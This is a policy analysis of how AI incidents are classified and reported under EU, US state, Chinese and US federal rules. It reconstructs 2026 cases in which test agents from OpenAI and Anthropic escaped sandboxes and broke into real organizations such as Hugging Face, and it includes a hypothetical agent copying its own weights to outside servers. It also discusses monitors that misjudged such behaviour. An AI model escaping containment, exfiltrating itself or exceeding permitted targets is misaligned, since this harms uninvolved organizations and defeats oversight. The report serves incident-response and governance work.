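Signing the code is optional. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's note, explains that the Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the act. A company that hasn't signed must still report without undue delay, but it hasn't been told how many days that means. The note adds that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

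None of the deadlines in the code triggers a restriction. The Commission can separately ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model under the act, but it decides case by case. The nearest thing to a link between report and response is the company's recommendation in its first report on what, if anything, the authorities should do.

### California and New York: someone has to be hurt

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

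- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

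The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of model behavior, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack.

Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police. The law therefore has two levels of urgency, and both apply only to events that qualify as critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The exception, as Sidhu and colleagues pointed out, is deception.

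Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then comply with the state law by following the federal standard. This would let California and the federal government share a reporting trigger without either rewriting its rules.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final text largely follows the definitions in California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident. The version that the legislature first passed in June 2025 was broader. It would have counted the "escape" of a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, as a safety incident if there was demonstrable evidence that the event increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. Governor Kathy Hochul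 then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53, which aligned the two states' reporting triggers but removed one that would have given earlier warning. Illinois legislators have also worked on a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

### China: four grades, each with its own command

China's national plan for cybersecurity emergencies, issued in 2017, sorts incidents into four grades, usually translated as particularly major, major, relatively major and general. Warnings for these grades are red, orange, yellow and blue, and the responses are numbered from I, the most serious, to IV.

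An incident's grade determines who leads the response. The central authorities set up a national command for a particularly major incident, while the affected region or ministry follows its own plan for the two lowest grades. This comes closer to a full tier than any of the Western AI rules do, because measures are attached to the grade.

Separate reporting rules, in force since November 2025, set numerical thresholds for the grades. An incident that causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000) is at least relatively major. The threshold is 20 million yuan for major incidents and 100 million for particularly major ones, and parallel criteria cover matters such as leaked personal data. Most organizations that run networks must report incidents graded relatively major or higher to the provincial cyberspace authority within four hours, while operators of critical infrastructure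 must report them within one hour.

TC260's guide for generative AI services applies the four-grade approach to AI. The guide is a recommended practice, not a law, and is useful mainly because the companies and officials who would use it already know the grades from ordinary cybersecurity. But the scale is built around damage to networks and the public, so it has no obvious place for an AI model that has done something alarming but caused little damage.

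### The American cyber scale, from white to black

The United States has had a common severity scale for cyber incidents since 2016, when President Obama ordered federal agencies to adopt one. It has six levels.

| Level | Color | Name | Kind of incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Baseline | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Low | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
| 2 | Yellow | Medium | Could have wider consequences |
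| 3 | Orange | High | Expected to have a measurable impact on national security, public safety or the economy, among other things |
| 4 | Red | Severe | Expected to have significant consequences |
| 5 | Black | Emergency | An imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives |

The wording of the U.S. scale mixes how likely the consequences are with how large they would be. An incident can move from green to yellow because officials have become less sure that it is harmless, even if it has done no new damage. The colors can also cause mistakes across borders because red is the top grade in China but the second-highest in the United States.

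According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, the national response plan applies from Level 2 upward, and from Level 3 an incident counts as "significant" and federal agencies form a coordination group. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, an article from the US Army War College, examines three cyber incidents with nationwide impact and finds that two fell short of the "significant" threshold. Without that designation, no coordination group formed automatically, which badly hampered the response. The article shows that a threshold can matter more than the rest of the scale, though three cases are too few to say how often a threshold is set in the wrong place.

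Federal cyber staff also use a numerical score to set priorities. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, they multiply the score for each answer by the weight of its category and add the results to get a number between 0 and 100, which they convert into a color. A simplified, invented version might have only three categories, which are present damage (weighted 50%), difficulty of recovery (30%) and potential future harm (20%). An escaped AI agent that has broken nothing might score 10, 20 and 90, for a total of 5 + 6 + 18 = 29, in the bottom third of the scale. The average hides the high score for potential harm, which is the problem that Gomez and colleagues' separate check for near misses was meant to solve.

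In November 2026, after a week of outages at airlines, banks and technology companies, Matthews reported in Newsweek that the United States had drawn up plans for a Level 5 attack (*US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*). The article describes plans that predated the outages, in a draft update of the national response plan. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released the draft in December 2024, and the public comment period closed in February 2025. US officials had found no evidence that the wider series of disruptions was coordinated or malicious.

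The draft covers incidents from Level 2 up and assigns roles. The FBI leads the investigation, CISA gives victims technical help, and the intelligence agencies assess the threat. CISA (2024) acknowledges in the draft that more specific issues need additional planning documents. Declaring Level 5, or "black," would therefore mobilize and coordinate agencies, but nothing in the accounts of the draft suggests that it would require an AI developer to stop a model or a cloud provider to suspend a customer.

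### "Super intelligence" and the October practices

According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order directs US federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and documents other than statutes. The law and the guidance may therefore use different terms for the same subject. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than any person, but in the federal documents it includes ordinary AI models that companies sell today. A foreign agency that receives notice of an "SI incident" could easily imagine something much worse than the sender meant.

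The most detailed of these documents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on October 16, 2026, by NIST (the national standards institute), the NSA (the signals intelligence agency) and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents.

The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules or safeguards its operator has set to limit the task or keep people in charge. An incident can qualify even if nobody is hurt and the effects stay inside the developer's own systems. The rules can be implicit, so actions the operator never explicitly forbade can also count.

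A footnote distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's network, but an agent that makes an unauthorized payment may cause only a control incident.

Under the American definition, a "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Europe's "near miss" can cover more serious events. An agent that escapes and does no damage has caused a full control incident under the American definition, but a near miss under the strict reading of the European code. A European official who hears that an American company had a "near-miss" may therefore think an agent escaped onto the internet when it never got out.

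"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The document treats those actions as instructed, so they don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. This is reasonable for a document about agents that depart from their orders, but awkward for a trigger, because investigators may take days to find out whether someone planted an instruction, and the company has to classify the event sooner.

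The TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticizes this exclusion and argues that the practices neglect the companies that agents break into. Mitiga has a commercial interest in those companies as customers, but the article is correct that the document is mainly for organizations that train or test agents. The document's reporting practices do include notifying victims.

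The agencies have supplied a common trigger and an outline of common measures, but no common grades to show which measures fit which event. The document says that incidents vary in severity and that how far some of its practices apply may depend on severity. It asks each operator to establish its own "severity scoring" for control incidents and near-misses, and lists "Incident Severity Scores" among the areas for future work. Two companies can therefore follow the guidance and score the same escape differently, one as a 2 and the other as a 5.

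The measures themselves are fairly strict. According to the National Law Review's summary, operators should automatically shut down the agent's run and pause similar agents, preserve the model's weights and logs as evidence, and revoke any passwords or keys the agent obtained. Before work resumes, operators should check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did, and senior leaders must judge the risk acceptable.

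Operators notify the parties whose systems the agent compromised, including any it only passed through to reach its target. They meet any legal duties that apply, then voluntarily share details with specialized centers at NIST and the NSA. They should also pass on lessons to infrastructure providers, which would include cloud companies, although these lessons would come too late to serve as an alert. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the final practice calls for public disclosure, where appropriate, "as early as feasible".

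The practices create no penalties, but Frances Green, the lawyer who summarized them in the National Law Review, expects courts and insurers to treat them as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. If she is right, the definition of a control incident could spread through contracts between developers and hosts before any legislature adopts it. A severity scale could spread the same way if one existed.

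### The November workshop report

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621, published November 2, 2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups. Participants wanted consistent terminology for classifying incidents and common formats for reporting them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also discussed contract terms that would say when a vendor must notify its customers. The October practices had left roughly the same issues for later.

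NIST plans to revise its main guide to handling cyber incidents and is considering splitting the revision in two. According to MeriTalk, Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, had already proposed separate streams of work for attacks on AI and harm caused by AI.

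An agent's break-in to a stranger's network belongs to both parts of this division. The victim has an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and the developer has an unintended action. If the two parts end up with different severity grades, the victim and the developer could both report correctly and still disagree about how bad the break-in was. The road map sets no deadlines, so a federal severity scale for AI incidents could be years away.

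### One escape under each set of rules

Suppose that on Monday, January 11, 2027, a developer in California is testing an agent on a long programming task. The agent finds a working password in an old file, uses it to enter a logistics company's servers, and copies its own weights there, though nobody told it to. The logistics company notices the extra traffic, and on Wednesday, January 13, the developer learns its model is responsible. The two companies delete the copy. No one is hurt, no customer data leaks, and the cleanup costs $40,000.

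The developer is large enough for every law to apply and has signed the European code. For the Chinese rules, the logistics company's servers are assumed to be in China.

| Rule | Does the event count? | Grade | Who must hear, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, as self-exfiltration, unless the act's definition of harm prevails | None; five-day class | AI Office, by January 18, then updates and a final report |
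| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, because the agent is not a high-risk system | None | Nobody |
| California, SB 53 | No, unless the agent deceived the developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | None | Nobody; otherwise the Office of Emergency Services, by January 28 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Probably no, for the same reasons | None | Nobody; otherwise the state, within 72 hours |
| US cyber severity scale | Yes, as a cyber incident at the logistics company | Probably 1 (green) | No duty arises from the grade |
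| October 2026 practices | Yes, as a control incident | Whatever the developer's own scale gives | The logistics company; voluntarily, NIST and the NSA |
| China's cyber incident rules | Yes | Probably general, the lowest | No four-hour report, since losses are far below 5 million yuan |
| TC260 guide | Probably, if the agent is part of a generative AI service | Probably general | No legal duty, since the guide is only recommended |

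Only the European code sets a firm deadline for reporting the escape, and only under the doubtful reading. The American practices are meant for events like the escape, but they don't give it a common grade or require anyone to tell the government. The American and Chinese cyber scales grade it low because they grade by damage, and there was little.

If the logistics company counts as critical infrastructure, a 2022 federal law would require it to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) found that the final rule was still under White House review on November 11. In any case, the duty would fall on the victim, who may not know that an AI agent was behind the break-in.

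Small changes to the scenario would greatly change the results. If the agent had altered its own logs to hide the copying, the developer would need to judge whether this deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The event could then become reportable in California and New York, even though the cost would still be $40,000. If instead the break-in had stopped a conveyor belt and injured a warehouse worker's hand, California could count it as a loss of control causing bodily injury, although the agent would be no more dangerous than before. If an attacker had planted the instruction to copy the weights, the event would no longer be a control incident under the October practices, but the European five-day deadline would still apply.

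The logistics company may also rent its servers from a cloud provider. Under the European code and the two state laws, the developer reports to public authorities, but none of the three requires it to tell the cloud provider that a copy of its model has been running on the provider's machines.

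## What the 2026 agent incidents record about who declared what

Something close to that invented escape had already happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but did not know whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI took a week longer than the attack lasted to discover that they were its own. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had also broken into outside organizations. The companies described these events in ordinary words, and none cited a tier from its published scale.

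### Two early chances to stop

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone, many of them without internet access. By late May, some agents in training were getting online and using a shared software server as a message board, and an internal team noticed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the first security incident in July did not know about the message board or see why it mattered.

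On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. According to the company's technical report, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. They also saw that agents were using a server to exchange messages and reach other systems. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. In effect, they had the power to declare an emergency two weeks before the attack and declined to use it.

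The agents' traffic then knocked the server out on July 4. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, and took it offline. It rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet a day later.

The label "security incident" probably shaped that response. Revoking passwords and rebuilding the machine are sensible measures for a compromised server. If the responders had classed the event as agents acting outside their instructions, they would have had to ask whether to keep running the agents. OpenAI now says such behavior doesn't always fit the usual safety or security categories.

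OpenAI did warn one outsider, JFrog, which makes the server software. On July 6, within a day of opening the incident, it told JFrog about the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI was following the software industry's long-standing custom of privately reporting flaws to the maker, but no similar custom covered a warning that its agents had been getting out.

### The victim speaks first

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. Agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, took working passwords and downloaded four private code repositories.

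Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from end to end. Hugging Face gave the intrusion no severity grade. The company closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the matter to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model was responsible.

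Hugging Face then tried to analyze the attack logs with leading commercial models from other AI companies, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, on its own machines. The filters could not distinguish a victim responding to an emergency from an attacker. A shared alert could have prompted providers to relax them for a named responder, but only if the providers could verify that the responder was a victim, since an attacker could claim the same.

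### How OpenAI found out

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. At that point, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, an alert notified OpenAI of odd activity in its own network. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. The 30-minute limit that OpenAI now sets for its most serious alerts would have expired well before that.

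The connection emerged on July 20. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them, but it had already replaced two. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favorite detail. The two companies made the attribution by comparing evidence, and OpenAI's account describes no role for a government reporting channel.

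On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it was responsible for what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident", but cited no tier. A week later, it added that it would refer the incident to its safety committees under its Preparedness Framework once its own review was complete. The framework's levels grade capabilities, not events, so it is unsurprising that OpenAI cited it for a later review rather than to assign a tier.

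The restrictions were still substantial. On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut most of the research environment's access to the internet. By July 23, it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the attack, and on July 25 it stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives. On July 29, it found another version still in use and shut it down. If a company took nine days to find every copy on systems it controlled, carrying out an order to withdraw a model from several independent hosts could easily take longer.

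### A tier for the model that attacked nobody

OpenAI did cite a tier that summer, but for Astra, which had no part in the attack. OpenAI restricted Astra when it announced on August 7 that the model might have a Critical cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

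In the best-known pause, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed this on August 18, when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company cited both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, though its *Path to Astra* (2026) ties the two-week pause more closely to the attack. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, and the public learned of this four days later.

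The Critical tier led to restrictions on Astra, but OpenAI cited no tier when it restricted the model that led the attack. A cloud provider or government that watched only for declared tiers would have worried about Astra and missed the other model, although OpenAI had shut that model down by then.

On August 26, OpenAI published its technical report and a summary in which it called the attack a "warning shot" and discussed it as a failure of both alignment and security. OpenAI also promised severity levels for signs of misbehavior, a response for each level, and clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve its restart, all of which had been missing in June. The severity levels were still in development. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the report as showing that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others.

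METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis the same day. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That period covers the attack but excludes the June 27 decision, the incident opened on July 5 and the shutdowns after July 19. The analysis therefore offers little check on OpenAI's account of who declared what, and when.

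### Anthropic changes its label

After reading OpenAI's July 21 announcement, Anthropic began searching its own test records on July 23 and reviewed 141,006 runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it stopped all cyber evaluations that same day, when it first saw signs of trouble, and had identified three incidents by July 24. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and the public on July 30.

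In each incident, Claude had been doing a hacking exercise against a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, and it broke into real systems. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the break-ins. A law that relies on victims to report, like the pending American rules for critical infrastructure, would have produced no report from either of them at that point.

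Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but withdrew that judgment in a later assessment. It now attributes the behavior to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning about whether the targets were real, and a reckless willingness to cause harm for the sake of the task. It admits that it relied too much on what the models said they believed. It also initially missed a fourth incident, from January, which it found in August while gathering records for METR.

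The change of label could matter to a regulator, even though the underlying facts about the attacks had barely changed. Under the October 2026 federal practices, a control incident requires significant "uninstructed" actions. The incidents look like doubtful cases in Anthropic's July account, in which the models did what the exercise asked, and much clearer ones in its later account.

The later assessment also includes color ratings, from red (more concerning) to green (less concerning), for three aspects of each model's conduct. Claude Mythos 5 received two reds and an orange for an incident in which it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 received a green and two yellows. In July, Anthropic had described the Opus incident, which exposed several hundred rows of a company's live data, as the one with the most serious impact. Anthropic calls its ratings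 subjective, and they grade conduct rather than damage. Ranking the incidents by damage would put the Opus incident first, while ranking them by conduct would put it last, so a single combined score could not preserve both orderings.

### How long each step took

The table counts days from the start of each event. Anthropic gives only the month for its earlier incidents, so those rows show ranges or minimums.

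| Incident | Start | Developer discovers its model's role | Developer notifies those affected | Developer first restricts the testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | 9 days | 9 days | 8 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | 85 to 114 days | 88 to 117 days | 84 to 113 days |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | At least 182 days | After discovery, on an unstated date | At least 173 days, through the stop prompted by the other three |

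Both companies stopped testing on suspicion, so some restrictions came before discovery. OpenAI's count also favors the company. It took nearly eight weeks to stop the tests, counting from the internal team's sighting in late May.

Nearly all the delay came before the developers knew their models were responsible. Once they knew, OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and Anthropic sent its notices within three days. The European code's deadlines start only once a company suspects its own model, so shorter deadlines would have saved at most a few days in these cases. To save weeks, the companies would have had to detect the behavior sooner or take earlier signs more seriously.

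OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible but was made in hindsight, and the June 27 alert shows that people can receive a warning and carry on. Anthropic also tested its monitors against its own incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behavior reliably. Another set, which reviews the model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

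These figures can't support an average. They cover only incidents that somebody found, and Anthropic's first search missed one. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported no other cases as severe, which is reassuring, though it ran the search itself. The companies also supply most of the dates and descriptions. OpenAI's first statement didn't mention the June alert or the July 5 incident, and its fuller account came five weeks later. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it broader terms than it had at OpenAI. For an initial eight weeks, METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information.

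The larger gap in the record is that no shared scale was in force, and there is no comparable incident in which one was. A common "Level 3" on July 5 might have led Hugging Face to replace exposed credentials before the weekend. But OpenAI's staff, who saw only a compromised server, might instead have declared a Level 1.

### Whose word each party acted on

The hosts mostly acted on what they could see themselves. Hugging Face contained the attack before OpenAI knew about it. PyPI, the public library of Python software, automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, with no warning from Anthropic. Agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it to launch part of the attack. OpenAI's report cites Modal's confirmation that the platform itself remained secure. OpenAI ran the compromised research cluster on a commercial cloud service,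 but its account of the initial response describes no action by that provider.

Governments were mostly told about incidents. Hugging Face went to law enforcement, and OpenAI told the White House about Astra. In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running the agent itself. On August 4, it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the restrictions they describe, and neither describes a government order.

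The clearest case of one party acting on another's declaration is Anthropic's search, which Anthropic says was prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. The two-day gap is consistent with that. The disclosure helped because it explained that OpenAI's models had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed test, so Anthropic knew what to look for. With only a tier number, Anthropic would have known to worry but not where to look. A shared scale would probably need a short account of the facts alongside every declared level.

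Contracts extended some restrictions to outside testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models, then asked every organization that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept a set of practices. Testing resumed on those terms. One practice requires the tester to monitor each run and, if the agent goes beyond its permitted targets, to alert a person and end the exercise. OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to the outside firms that run its riskier tests.

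This approach can be quick because it needs no legislation, but a firm that works for both developers may end up with two sets of rules. The developers' responses already differ. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspected escape, ends the task and then alerts a person. In OpenAI's research systems, as of August, staff still decided whether to pause, under the 30-minute limit. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, so the two approaches may converge.

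### Whether one company's pause moved another

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's August 18 announcement with Anthropic's statement four days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On that reading, OpenAI paused despite Anthropic's confidence, and the pause put pressure on Anthropic.

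Two weeks later, on August 31, Anthropic revealed that it had also suspended some reinforcement learning on unreleased models. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, calls the company the second leading lab to reveal a temporary training pause. Anthropic said the pause had lasted several weeks and most of the work had resumed, so it must have started before OpenAI's announcement on August 18. OpenAI also described its two-week pause in the past tense. The order of the announcements therefore doesn't show which company influenced the other.

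OpenAI and Anthropic may have influenced each other in private, but the simpler explanation is that both were responding to the same July events. Anthropic presents its pause as part of its response to its own incidents and the one at the UK institute. It says OpenAI's disclosure made clear that Anthropic should strengthen its test environments, but it does not say that OpenAI's pause affected its decision. OpenAI restarted its large run without waiting for Anthropic, three days before Anthropic's pause became public.

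"Pause" also meant different things at the two companies. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest run for longer. Anthropic suspended only the higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks a model practices on, and kept some of them closed until staff could review them by hand. This may be how Anthropic could say in mid-August that its models required no pause while some of their training was on hold. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) treats the two as the same step, understandably, since neither company had published a definition distinguishing them.

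Other restrictions did not become public for months. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month after finding that its checks couldn't keep up with flawed environments, and it flagged more than a tenth of the environments for repair. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new product features. Competitors who might have matched these steps had no public account of the freeze until August 31.

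Anthropic believes a company can put safety ahead of speed on its own, but that pacing the whole industry requires coordination with government that outsiders can understand and verify. Anthropic has an interest in its rivals slowing down too, though that doesn't make its view wrong. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that the length and strength of the companies' efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

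## Desk tests, exercises and experiments on conflicting levels

The summer's incidents happened without a shared scale, so they can't show how well one would have worked. Desk tests offer indirect evidence. Someone writes rules for declaring a level, then applies them on paper to real events to see which would qualify. The study behind the Moltbook example is one such test. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is a fuller version that examines when an AI incident needs a response from more than one country.

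Their procedure has three possible outcomes. "Escalate" calls for an international response, and "alert" means sharing information or offering support. "Discard" means that no other country needs to act, though the developer or a national regulator still might. The team offers the procedure as a common reference point that harmonizes triggers, and leaves each party to choose its own response.

### Eight questions in order

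The team began with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and older fields such as public health and finance. It looked for criteria that are relevant to the decision, have a precedent elsewhere and need only the information an assessor would have early on. It merged some, dropped others and ended up with eight questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI a cause? | Continue | Discard, unless the assessor is unsure |
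| Is the system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| Did AI give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, have a dangerous model's weights leaked, or has the developer lost control? | Escalate | Continue |
| Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | Grade them together | Grade it alone |
| Has harm reached level 4 or 5 in any category? | Escalate | Continue |
| Does spread across borders call for international coordination? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases | Continue |
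| Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | Escalate | Continue |
| Did a near miss expose a serious weakness that other systems may share? | Alert | Discard |

On the question about spread, confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate an incident. If harm is still spreading and could cross a border, the incident escalates when containing it requires action abroad or the harm can't be undone. Otherwise it gets an alert.

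The team dropped intent as a criterion because assessors can rarely determine it at the start. World Health Organization rules also apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. The US federal definition of a control incident, however, depends on whether an attacker instructed the agent. An escaped agent could therefore trigger escalation under the Gomez procedure before its developer knew whether the federal definition applied.

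### Ten incidents, three outcomes

Five of the ten incidents escalated, two produced alerts and three were discards.

| Incident | Outcome | Relevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed spies used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure | Escalate | Targets in several countries |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexual images of people without consent | Escalate | About 6,700 images an hour at the peak |
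| Moltbook's exposed database | Alert | Researchers found it before any known attacker |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | No single event to investigate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert | Its operator and model remained unidentified |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
| The Israeli military's reported AI targeting systems | Discard | Military use |
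| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI might have given a warning but didn't cause the attack |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate | Several linked cases |
| Pro-Kremlin websites planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Harm that is very hard to reverse |

The team also varied the details of each case, such as the number of countries involved, to find where the outcome would change.

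The five-two-three split is less firm than it looks. The test discarded the military case as out of scope, although the written procedure excludes no field of use. Gomez and colleagues estimate that the case would have reached severity 5, so following the published questions would have made it a sixth escalation. The two Russian cases also overlap, because both include the same entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures.

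The write-up also gives two explanations for why the Grok case escalated. In the first, it escalated on the severity question, after the assessors added up the harm from all the images. In the second, no category of harm rose above level 3, and the case escalated because it crossed borders. The difference would matter in a purely domestic case, which an assessor would escalate under the first explanation but might not under the second.

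The team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and decided the outcomes. No independent panel had decided in advance which incidents should be escalated, so the test can't give an error rate. It can show where a rule is ambiguous or depends on facts that are missing, and most of the findings are of that kind. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking the procedure through exercises with people from several kinds of organization.

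### Why losing control counts before anyone is hurt

Under the procedure, a loss-of-control incident escalates at once if the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down a system or network of agents, even if nobody has been hurt. The team gives three reasons for acting this early: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. The precedent is a short list of diseases, including smallpox and SARS, that countries must report to the World Health Organization however few people are ill.

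The procedure's method for judging irreversibility provides another argument. An assessor checks, in order, whether someone can stop the harmful process, whether the responsible party can regain control, whether engineers can restore the earlier technical state, and whether society can recover. For each step, the assessor estimates D, the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). If control is permanently lost, D is automatically 1 for the remaining steps, because nobody can repair a system they can't direct.

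Early estimates of D vary widely, so the procedure uses the worst case that fits the first reports. The team's formula for total loss multiplies the cost per victim by the number of victims and by D, then adds the cost of adapting to a new normal. Suppose an incident affects 1,000 firms at $10,000 each, and adapting costs $2 million. The loss is $3 million if D is 0.1 and $11 million if D is 0.9. An assessor who starts with the low figure may stand down a response that is hard to restart later.

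RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that companies' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate risks and that there is no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments work with developers on a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it.

The ten incidents did little to test this trigger. None is a clear case of a developer losing control of its own system, and the test predates the attack on Hugging Face. The closest case is the coding agent that attacked a volunteer. Read literally, the trigger might apply to an agent whose developer nobody has identified, but the test rated that incident only an alert. The trigger also depends on the developer knowing it has a problem. During the July attack, OpenAI could not have correctly judged whether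 the trigger applied because it didn't know the agents were its own.

### From data to definitions to triggers

That is a gap in data, the lowest of the study's three layers. Definitions depend on data, and triggers depend on definitions. California's rule on stolen model weights fails at the definitions layer, because its definition requires a death or injury that the developer may never see.

For the pro-Kremlin websites, the process fails at the first step because developers had no data to check against a definition. The network had more than 280 sites, and an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's stories 33% of the time. Intelligence agencies, journalists and auditors found the campaign, which nothing in any developer's own systems had revealed. A scale shared only by developers and cloud providers would not have helped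 them detect it, even if they had pooled all their records.

In a short summary of *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose mapping who can observe each stage of an incident. They also propose agreeing in advance on measurable proxies for legal phrases such as "an infringement of fundamental rights", which nobody can test for quickly during an incident.

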